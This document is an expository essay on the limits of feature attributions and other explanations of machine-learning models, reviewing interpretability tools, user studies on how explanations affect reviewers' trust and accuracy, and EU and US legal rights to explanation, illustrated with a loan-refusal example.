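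Work published in 2026 makes it easier to examine many prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model to group the units, a task researchers previously did by hand. Their software found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. They also annotated 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text and used another model to flag interesting ones for human review. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process and applies it to an entire dataset of questions about capitals.

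The 97 prompts support only a narrow general claim. If the 100 prompts were a random sample of such questions, the software could still miss the step in almost 8 per cent of all such questions, by the same kind of calculation as for the 300 decisions. Researchers also chose this task because they already understood it well. The Wikipedia experiment covers more varied text, but it only finds graphs worth a closer look, and nobody knows what the flagging model misses.

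*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) treats each turn of a conversation as one unit, which makes longer inputs manageable. In every case tested, its graphs gave a paragraph of the model's instructions more weight when the question was relevant to that paragraph than when the question was neutral. But each graph still describes only one conversation.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares several phrasings of the same fact and discards units whose activity moves in opposite directions for different phrasings. This is sensible for finding what the phrasings have in common, but an auditor might want to keep the discarded units because they could reveal a phrasing that the model handles differently.

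### Testing, proof and readable models

The most widely usable evidence for a claim about the whole model comes from testing it on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is faulty, a reviewer needs about 30,000 random cases without a fault. That is too many to read individually, but software can often check them. For example, a bank can take a million past applicants, remove the missed payments from their inputs, and count how often the predicted risk goes up. If it never does, the rate of this fault is probably below three in a million for similar applicants, but the test does not rule the fault out or cover other kinds of applicants.

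Formal verification can remove the statistical uncertainty by proving that a property holds for every input in a stated range. The loan formula is simple enough to verify by hand. The gradient for A, 0.20 + 0.15B, is at least 0.20 for every B between 0 and 1, so a missed payment never lowers the predicted risk, whatever the applicant's history. For a model with unknown inner workings, no number of attributions could prove this.

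For neural networks, verification software often calculates limits on each unit's output and passes them through the network. The function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level is a tiny example:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1).$$

If x lies between 0 and 2, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges proves that the output lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the output actually lies between 0 and 1. The software can split the range at x = 1 and repeat the calculation, which proves that the output is never negative, and further splits tighten the upper limit. But with many features, the number of pieces can grow until the calculation is impractical.

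Verification can also produce explanations with guarantees. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues look for a set of features whose values are sufficient for a decision, meaning that the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. If the bank refused everyone with a predicted risk above 0.20, a missed payment would be sufficient for refusal, because the prediction is then at least 0.25. This explains one applicant's refusal and also shows that every other applicant with a missed payment would be refused. Bassan and colleagues note that such explanations are hard to compute for large networks.

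A proof requires a property that can be stated precisely, such as "a missed payment never lowers the score" for a credit model. "The model never helps anyone make malware" can't be stated that precisely, because nobody can specify all the requests and answers it covers in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

A third possibility is to use a model simple enough for people to read in full. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should do this for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, and that simpler models are often about as accurate on well-structured data. One of her examples uses three rules to predict re-arrest within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader can work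 out the prediction for any defendant in a few seconds, including defendants no reviewer has seen.

Zachary Lipton, another computer scientist, had already objected in 2016 that a long list of rules or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Choosing a readable model can also reduce accuracy, as it did when the pneumonia researchers replaced their neural networks with logistic regression. No set of rules short enough to read does what a language model does. Rudin's advice is most persuasive for decisions such as lending and bail, where the inputs fit in a table and a short model may lose little accuracy.

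Even a reader who understands the whole model can't tell from it what causes the outcome, whether the target is right or whether the data were sound. Rudin's three rules, for example, are completely transparent, but they predict arrests, so a reader can't tell from them how many of the people they flag would commit a crime. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) makes the related point that, in science, accurate predictions show that a model matches the outcomes and a faithful explanation matches the model, but neither shows that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

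## How explanations affect the people who review decisions

If a doctor sees that a prediction of pneumonia depends on the patient's bones and not their lungs, they have a good reason to ignore it. Regulators have called for explanations of medical models partly because they hope clinicians will catch errors this way. Researchers have tested this with hospital clinicians and run related experiments with data scientists, fraud analysts and members of the public. Explanations often made people more willing to trust a model but seldom helped them tell when it was wrong.

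### Biased models with heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

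Each clinician assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see heatmaps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to the prediction.

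Without any help, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. This was a warning, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

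With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have done slight harm, or they may have prevented more than half of the damage from the biased models. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than this interval supports. The interval does rule out that heatmaps made the biased models safe to use.

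### Data scientists and their plots

Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Even data scientists find this difficult. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Some participants had SHAP plots, and the others had plots of an additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues used to predict hospital readmissions.

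The researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the predictions jumped at 38. They asked questions that pointed towards each problem, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Even so, the participants noticed fewer than three of the six problems on average. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with the ages. One saw the peak at 38, admitted not knowing why it was there, and decided that it "makes sense".

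Ten of the 11 questioned whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, but they could have raised that concern from the date of the data alone, without a plot.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation meant, and another 16.4 per cent could do so in part. More than half did not understand the scores at all, and often mistook them for the model's predictions or the true labels. Without telling them, the researchers showed some participants plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model they saw as ready.

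More experienced participants gave lower deployment ratings and read the plots more accurately. Participants in general found the additive model's plots easier to read than SHAP's. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, including Kaur, observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). The novices used these tools out of curiosity, while the experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution. The study was not an experiment, so it can't show whether the experts' caution led to better decisions.

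### More agreement, right or wrong

If a model is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it more often will tend to improve their results, even if they understand nothing new. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the earlier studies that found benefits from explanations had used such models. Their own study used three tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate.

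People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, a result known as complementary performance. Explanations did not increase this gain, but they made participants more likely to accept the model's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

Other researchers have mostly reached similar conclusions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that experiments have generally failed to confirm that explanations help people decide when to rely on a model and when to overrule it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes some studies in which explanations improved performance, but notes that people may simply have trusted the model blindly.

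An experiment that uses only correct advice can't show whether explanations improve people's judgment or just make them agree with the model more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who always agreed with the model would get a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing incorrect advice too.

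A large recent experiment did include incorrect advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without a model's help, and the model was right about exactly ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of help:

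- the prediction with the model's confidence level
- a heatmap of the areas that contributed to the prediction
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when participants had the model's help.

| Type of help | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
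|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall result and also misled people the most. Both follow from the same tendency to agree, because the overall change is just an average weighted by how often the model was right:

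$$\tfrac{10}{12}\times 13.4 - \tfrac{2}{12}\times 21.1 \approx 7.7.$$

Suppose the model were right only half the time for some group of patients, perhaps because the training data contained few of them. If people reacted to it in the same way, written explanations would reduce their accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 for the prediction alone. The explanation that looks best on average across all patients could therefore be the worst for patients the model often gets wrong.

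The heatmap, the closest of the four to a local feature attribution, made little difference. Its results were within a point of those for the plain prediction, whether the model was right or wrong. Written explanations clearly had more influence, but the evidence is not overwhelming that they did more harm than the plain prediction when the model was wrong (P = 0.035).

Part of this influence depended little on the quality of the explanation. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the model was right, poor written explanations still improved people's accuracy more than poor heatmaps or poor sets of similar images did. This suggests that many participants responded more to fluent text than to sound reasoning.

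These people's average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent, but the model's own accuracy was 83.3 per cent, so they would have done better to copy it every time. They agreed with it too rarely when it was right and too often when it was wrong, and none of the explanations helped them correct both errors.

### More confidence without more accuracy

Most of these medical explanations were heatmaps or written text. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested SHAP values on the kind of financial data companies use them for. The study's 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, which included credit applications and real financial transactions.

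For each case, participants saw the model's score and, usually, a bar chart of SHAP values with short written reasons. Some reviews had no explanation, for comparison. Participants then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. The researchers calculated the SHAP values in eight ways, which differed in how they filled in unknown features.

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, the odds ratios for a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, where 1 means no difference. These estimates are imprecise, and the highest is compatible with values from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

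The effect on confidence was clearer, with odds ratios between 1.49 and 1.58 for three versions. If participants would otherwise have felt strongly confident in half of their decisions, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 61 per cent.

The largest increase in decision confidence came from conditional SHAP, the version that can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Marginal SHAP, which most software uses, had an odds ratio of only 1.11, and the difference from no explanation was not statistically significant. The effect therefore depended a good deal on the version, although Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence".

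The researchers regard the result as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. That is plausible, but greater confidence doesn't establish it, because an analyst can also feel more confident about overruling the model. The finding that accuracy didn't improve is easier to accept, because five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and had no obvious commercial reason to want that finding.

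The researchers also checked whether common technical measures of an explanation's quality, such as its faithfulness to the model, predicted how clear people found it or how confident it made them. They found no positive association, so a company can't use a good score on these measures as evidence that its explanations will help the people who read them.

In the skin cancer experiment, lay participants' confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy when a written explanation accompanied a wrong prediction. An organisation may ask for a second opinion only when the first reviewer is unsure. If explanations make reviewers confident in their mistakes, a second reviewer will check fewer of those mistakes.

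### When the reviewer knows something the model doesn't

People with relevant knowledge can do better. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues showed photographs of skin conditions to 153 primary care physicians, who could suggest up to three diagnoses for each. This task was much harder than telling melanoma from a mole. Without help, the physicians' first suggestion was right 11.5 per cent of the time, and at least one of their suggestions was right 16.1 per cent of the time. With the model's help, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

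*Nature Medicine* published the final version of both experiments in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the model gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that they did best with the prediction alone and that written explanations helped them least. Xu suggests that a physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, whereas a layperson may use the explanation to form an opinion.

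A less flattering reason why bad advice did so little harm is that physicians who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. They also ignored a lot of good advice, since one of their three suggestions was right only about 60 per cent of the time with help, while the model was right in about 79 per cent of cases. Still, Xu's interpretation has some support from 320 medical students who did the same task and, according to Columbia DBMI, deferred to incorrect advice noticeably more than the experienced physicians did.

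Some participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the model's, and others saw the model's first. Among both physicians and laypeople, those who saw the model's diagnosis first did worse when it was wrong. This is a good reason to ask reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the prediction, a precaution that takes little effort.

Other specialists have also gained more from a prediction than from its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without help, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions and 88.5 per cent when they also had attribution maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

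A different kind of explanation had a better result in an experiment on parole decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal expertise granted or denied parole in three conditions: alone, with a computer's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the computer's supposed ethnic bias. Participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone, but the improvement over recommendations without charts was marginal.

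The researchers had produced the bias figures in the charts with a random number generator, so the charts didn't describe a real model. They weren't feature attributions either. The participants can't have learned anything true from them about how the recommendations were made. The charts may have reminded participants to watch for bias, including their own. That would be useful, but a written warning might work as well.

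The most convincing evidence that people can add something to a model comes from a trial involving real child protection decisions. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether workers could use an algorithm when deciding which cases to investigate. With a sample of 4,681, they found that access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 per cent and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children.

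The workers directed investigations towards children at greater risk, but they did not mechanically follow the algorithm. Notes from their discussions suggest that it drew their attention to other information that complemented the prediction. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the algorithm would be more efficient and equitable than the algorithm alone. The trial tested access to the algorithm, not explanations of its output, so it provides no evidence that the workers needed an attribution to get these results.

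## What a reviewer may conclude, and what further evidence to ask for

Unlike the child protection workers, who could consult the rest of a family's file as well as the algorithm's score, a refused loan applicant usually has only what the lender tells them. Laws in Europe and the United States therefore entitle applicants to the lender's reasons, which is different from entitling them to evidence that the decision was sound. An attribution can help the lender give reasons but contributes little to such evidence.

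### Legal rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated system alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. A dispute over a phone contract clarified this right. An Austrian operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The company told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested her credit standing was very good.

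A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the company had to disclose. This included the personal data the company had used, the formula, and the value assigned to CK for each factor. Those values come close to an attribution. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check the explanation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard. People can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, clear enough for them to understand which data the system used and to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would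 have led to a different result.

That information is the model response, which an attribution doesn't provide. In the loan example, the bank could tell the applicant that the model would have put their risk at 15 per cent without the missed payment, or at 25 per cent with a longer history, both below the bank's limit of 30 per cent.

Attributions also don't reliably show which data the system used, because the model may have used a feature that scores zero. People may not understand a bare list of decimals either, since few of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey understood such scores. A lender could still use an attribution to choose which facts to mention, then explain them in words and add the results of a few direct queries.

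A company can't withhold everything by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the protected information to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The authority or court may therefore get evidence that the applicant never sees.

That GDPR right concerns decisions made solely by automated means. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on credit agreements for consumers* (2023) is wider, because it covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. According to The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), the directive applies from 20 November 2026 to loans of up to 100,000 euros and to some interest-free and deferred-payment credit. The text reproduced by Lawplayer lets consumers ask for human intervention, including a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of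 the assessment and its logic and risks. Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules* describes Dutch draft rules under which consumers can also ask for a review of the decision.

An attribution covers part of the logic behind a decision. The risks could also include faulty records or a model trained on too few similar people, and a lender would have to check for these in other ways. A reviewer also needs the power to correct the file and run the model again, or they may only reread the same numbers.

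Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with a model's help as well as fully automated ones. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that this list includes creditworthiness assessments but not the detection of financial fraud.

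An attribution can't show the system's role in a decision, because it only divides up a score. The same attribution could come from a bank where a score above 0.30 means automatic refusal, or from one where it sends the file to a loan officer who approves half of such applicants.

Article 86 of the AI Act probably has no practical effect yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems. For credit scoring and the other listed uses, those rules apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation didn't postpone Article 86 itself, but according to slides from the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so nobody is yet subject to the article.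 The slides concern an earlier proposal, but the final regulation postpones the same sections, so the reasoning still seems to hold. Even after December 2027, a bank may be able to keep using an older credit model outside the Act until it significantly changes the model's design.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right, so a loan applicant will often rely on the GDPR or the credit directive instead. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively.

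The AI Act covers soundness in separate requirements for high-risk systems, which address risks such as bias and poor accuracy. These requirements are among those postponed. A lender could therefore clearly and truthfully explain a decision made by a model that fails them.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have long required lenders to tell refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. It isn't enough to say that they failed to reach the required score. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An attribution suits this duty well because it ranks the factors in a score.

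The ranking of reasons still depends on which group the applicant is compared with. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. For a scorecard that adds up points, these differences from the average are SHAP values with two different backgrounds.

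SHAP can make both comparisons for the loan model, but they give different reasons for the refusal. Compared with all applicants, the missed payment gets 0.25 and the short history gets 0.095. The applicants who only just pass the bank's limit have a missed payment and a long history, and their predicted risk is 0.25. Compared with them, the missed payment gets zero and the short history gets 0.25. A letter based on the first comparison would give the missed payment as the main reason, while a letter based on the second would mention only the short history. Both letters would be correct for their comparison, but neither would show that the bank was right to refuse.

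### What the two numbers support

Suppose a reviewer at the bank receives a printout with two lines: missed payment +0.25, short history +0.095. If the bank calculated these values exactly, using marginal SHAP with its applicants as the background, they support four sentences:

- The applicant's predicted risk is 34.5 percentage points above the average for that background.
- Under SHAP's rule, 25 of those points go to the missed payment and 9.5 to the short history.
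- The model's output depends on both features, at least for some of the combinations that the software tried.
- The file that the model scored contained a missed payment and a short history.

The reviewer also needs the predicted risk, which these two lines don't give. A gap of 34.5 points could mean a predicted risk of 0.50 against an average of 0.155, or 0.90 against an average of 0.555.

Other sentences may sound just as natural, but they need evidence from elsewhere.

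| Sentence that the printout doesn't support | Evidence to ask for | Who can usually provide it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant really missed a payment. | The original payment records | The applicant and the bank's account staff |
| The missed payment matters more than the short history. | Attributions against other backgrounds, and direct queries | Anyone who can run the model |
| Clearing the missed payment would cut the score by 0.25. | A direct query | Anyone who can run the model |
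| Missed payments cause default. | A causal study, ideally a randomised trial | The bank, over months or years |
| Default is the right target. | A check against the intended quantity, such as money lost | The people who set lending policy and keep the loss records |
| The data represented applicants with short histories fairly. | A data audit | The people who collected the records and made the earlier decisions |
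| The model is safe to deploy. | Tests on the people the bank will score | An independent validator with access to the model |

### Getting the missing evidence

The direct query takes one extra prediction and gives a cut of 0.35 for this applicant. In a real file, one missed payment may affect several fields, such as the number of late payments and the months since the last one. The analyst has to change these fields together, or the query will describe an impossible applicant. The reviewer should also check that the analyst used the model version that made the decision.

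A causal study takes longer, but it can be small if the effect is large. The bank could choose 100 customers with short histories who are about to miss a payment, and give a random half of them a payment holiday. At the high-fee lender described earlier, about 25 of the 50 customers without a holiday would default, compared with seven or eight of the 50 with one. At the low-fee lender, where job losses cause the defaults, about 25 would default in each group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall in defaults from 50 to 45 per cent, the bank would need nearly 1,600 customers in each group.

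This trial is for managers who want to use payment holidays to prevent defaults. A caseworker deciding on one application doesn't need it, because they can check the payment record and run a few queries in minutes.

To check the target, the bank first has to write down what it wants to know. If it wants to know how much money it will lose, it can compare the losses on past loans that had the same predicted risk, as Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with the same score. Suppose that, at a predicted risk of 0.25, the bank lost an average of 600 euros on unsecured loans but only 200 euros on car loans, because it could sell the cars. A model that predicts default would treat the two kinds of loan as equally risky, although the bank loses three times as much on the unsecured loans.

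The reviewer should also ask exactly what counts as a default. A customer who falls ninety days behind and then repays everything has defaulted at one of the two lenders described earlier but not at the other.

A data audit can start with three counts for each group: how many people applied, how many the lender approved, and how many have a recorded outcome. At the bank that approved 200 of 1,000 applicants with short histories, a reviewer could see from these counts that 800 outcomes are missing, but not how many of those people would have defaulted.

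An audit by ethnicity usually requires records of ethnicity, which European law protects strictly. The Digital Omnibus lets the providers and users of AI systems process such data in some circumstances if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must delete the records once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

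The claim that the model is "safe to deploy" is too vague to test. The bank has to replace it with specific claims, such as "About a quarter of applicants with a predicted risk of 25 per cent go on to default" or "Fewer than one refusal in 100 depends on a wrong record". A validator can test the second claim by checking the files behind a random sample of refusals, though this check has the same limits as the sample of 300 decisions discussed earlier.

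The first claim is harder to test, because the validator needs to know who defaulted. If the bank plans to approve people it used to refuse, their outcomes will be missing here too. The bank could first make a limited number of loans to these people and compare the defaults with the predictions before it lends more widely.

An applicant or a campaign group cannot get most of this evidence, but public bodies have more power to obtain it. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation kept under the Act if they need it for their work. They apply to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act and can obtain the documents from the company.

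### What a reporting checklist adds

A better printout would help with some of these problems. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and their ten-item checklist is meant to get researchers to report them. They organise the assumptions around five choices, which the table applies to the loan applicant's SHAP values.

| Choice | Question | Answer for the loan applicant |
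|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | The software fills it in from the background, whatever the known features are. |
| Reference | What is the case compared with? | All applicants, whose average predicted risk is 0.155. |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the case? | Doesn't apply. Integrated Gradients needs one. |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count as close to the case? | Doesn't apply. LIME needs one. |
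| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | Doesn't apply. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs one. |

From these answers, a reviewer can see why another method or background would give different numbers, and can tell whether the software used marginal or conditional SHAP. A reviewer who also has access to the model and the background data can recalculate the attribution to check it.

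Reporting the assumptions also discourages causal claims. If a lender states no assumptions about how the data arose, the reviewer has no basis for interpreting the attribution causally.

But even complete answers to all five questions would not show how the model responds to extra borrowing. The answers would be the same for three of the credit-limit models described earlier, which each respond differently.

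The two lenders could also give identical answers, so the checklist doesn't answer the questions about causes, the target and the training data. A full account of how the bank calculated one attribution also doesn't show how the model treats the next applicant. The checklist's stated purpose is reproducible reporting of the assumptions behind an attribution, so it would be a mistake for a supervisor to accept a completed checklist as a validation of the model.

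### Good uses for an attribution

Attributions are useful for finding errors in a file. Suppose the applicant sees that a missed payment added 0.25 to their score, but they have never missed one. They complain, and the bank discovers that it credited the payment to somebody else's account. After the bank corrects the record, the model returns a score of 0.15 instead of 0.50. A letter that mentioned only a high score would not have shown the applicant what to check.

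An attribution won't reveal every such error. If the bank wrongly records a high earner's income as average, income may get an attribution near zero, which gives nobody a reason to check it. The applicant should therefore be able to check all the recorded facts, including those with small attributions. In the phone contract case, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that, separately from the right to an explanation, the GDPR gives people access to their data so that they can check that it is correct.

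Attributions can also prompt good questions, as the letters highlighted on the X-rays did for DeGrave and colleagues. If an applicant's postcode has a large attribution, a bank auditor might ask whether the postcode stands in for ethnicity. The auditor would then compare approval rates and run the model with other postcodes. These checks are still needed when an attribution looks reasonable.

Finally, an attribution can help a lender state which recorded facts its model used. For the loan applicant, the bank could write:

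"Our model put your risk of default at 50 per cent, and our limit is 30 per cent. The model used two facts, a missed payment and a short account history. If either fact alone had been different, your risk would have been below our limit. If either is wrong, please tell us, and we will correct it and recalculate your risk."

Here the bank can name every fact because the model has only two features, and the claim about a different result comes from querying the model directly. If the model had 200 features, a letter naming them all would be unreadable. The bank could then use attributions to choose which facts to include, confirm their effect with queries, and send the full list to anyone who asks.
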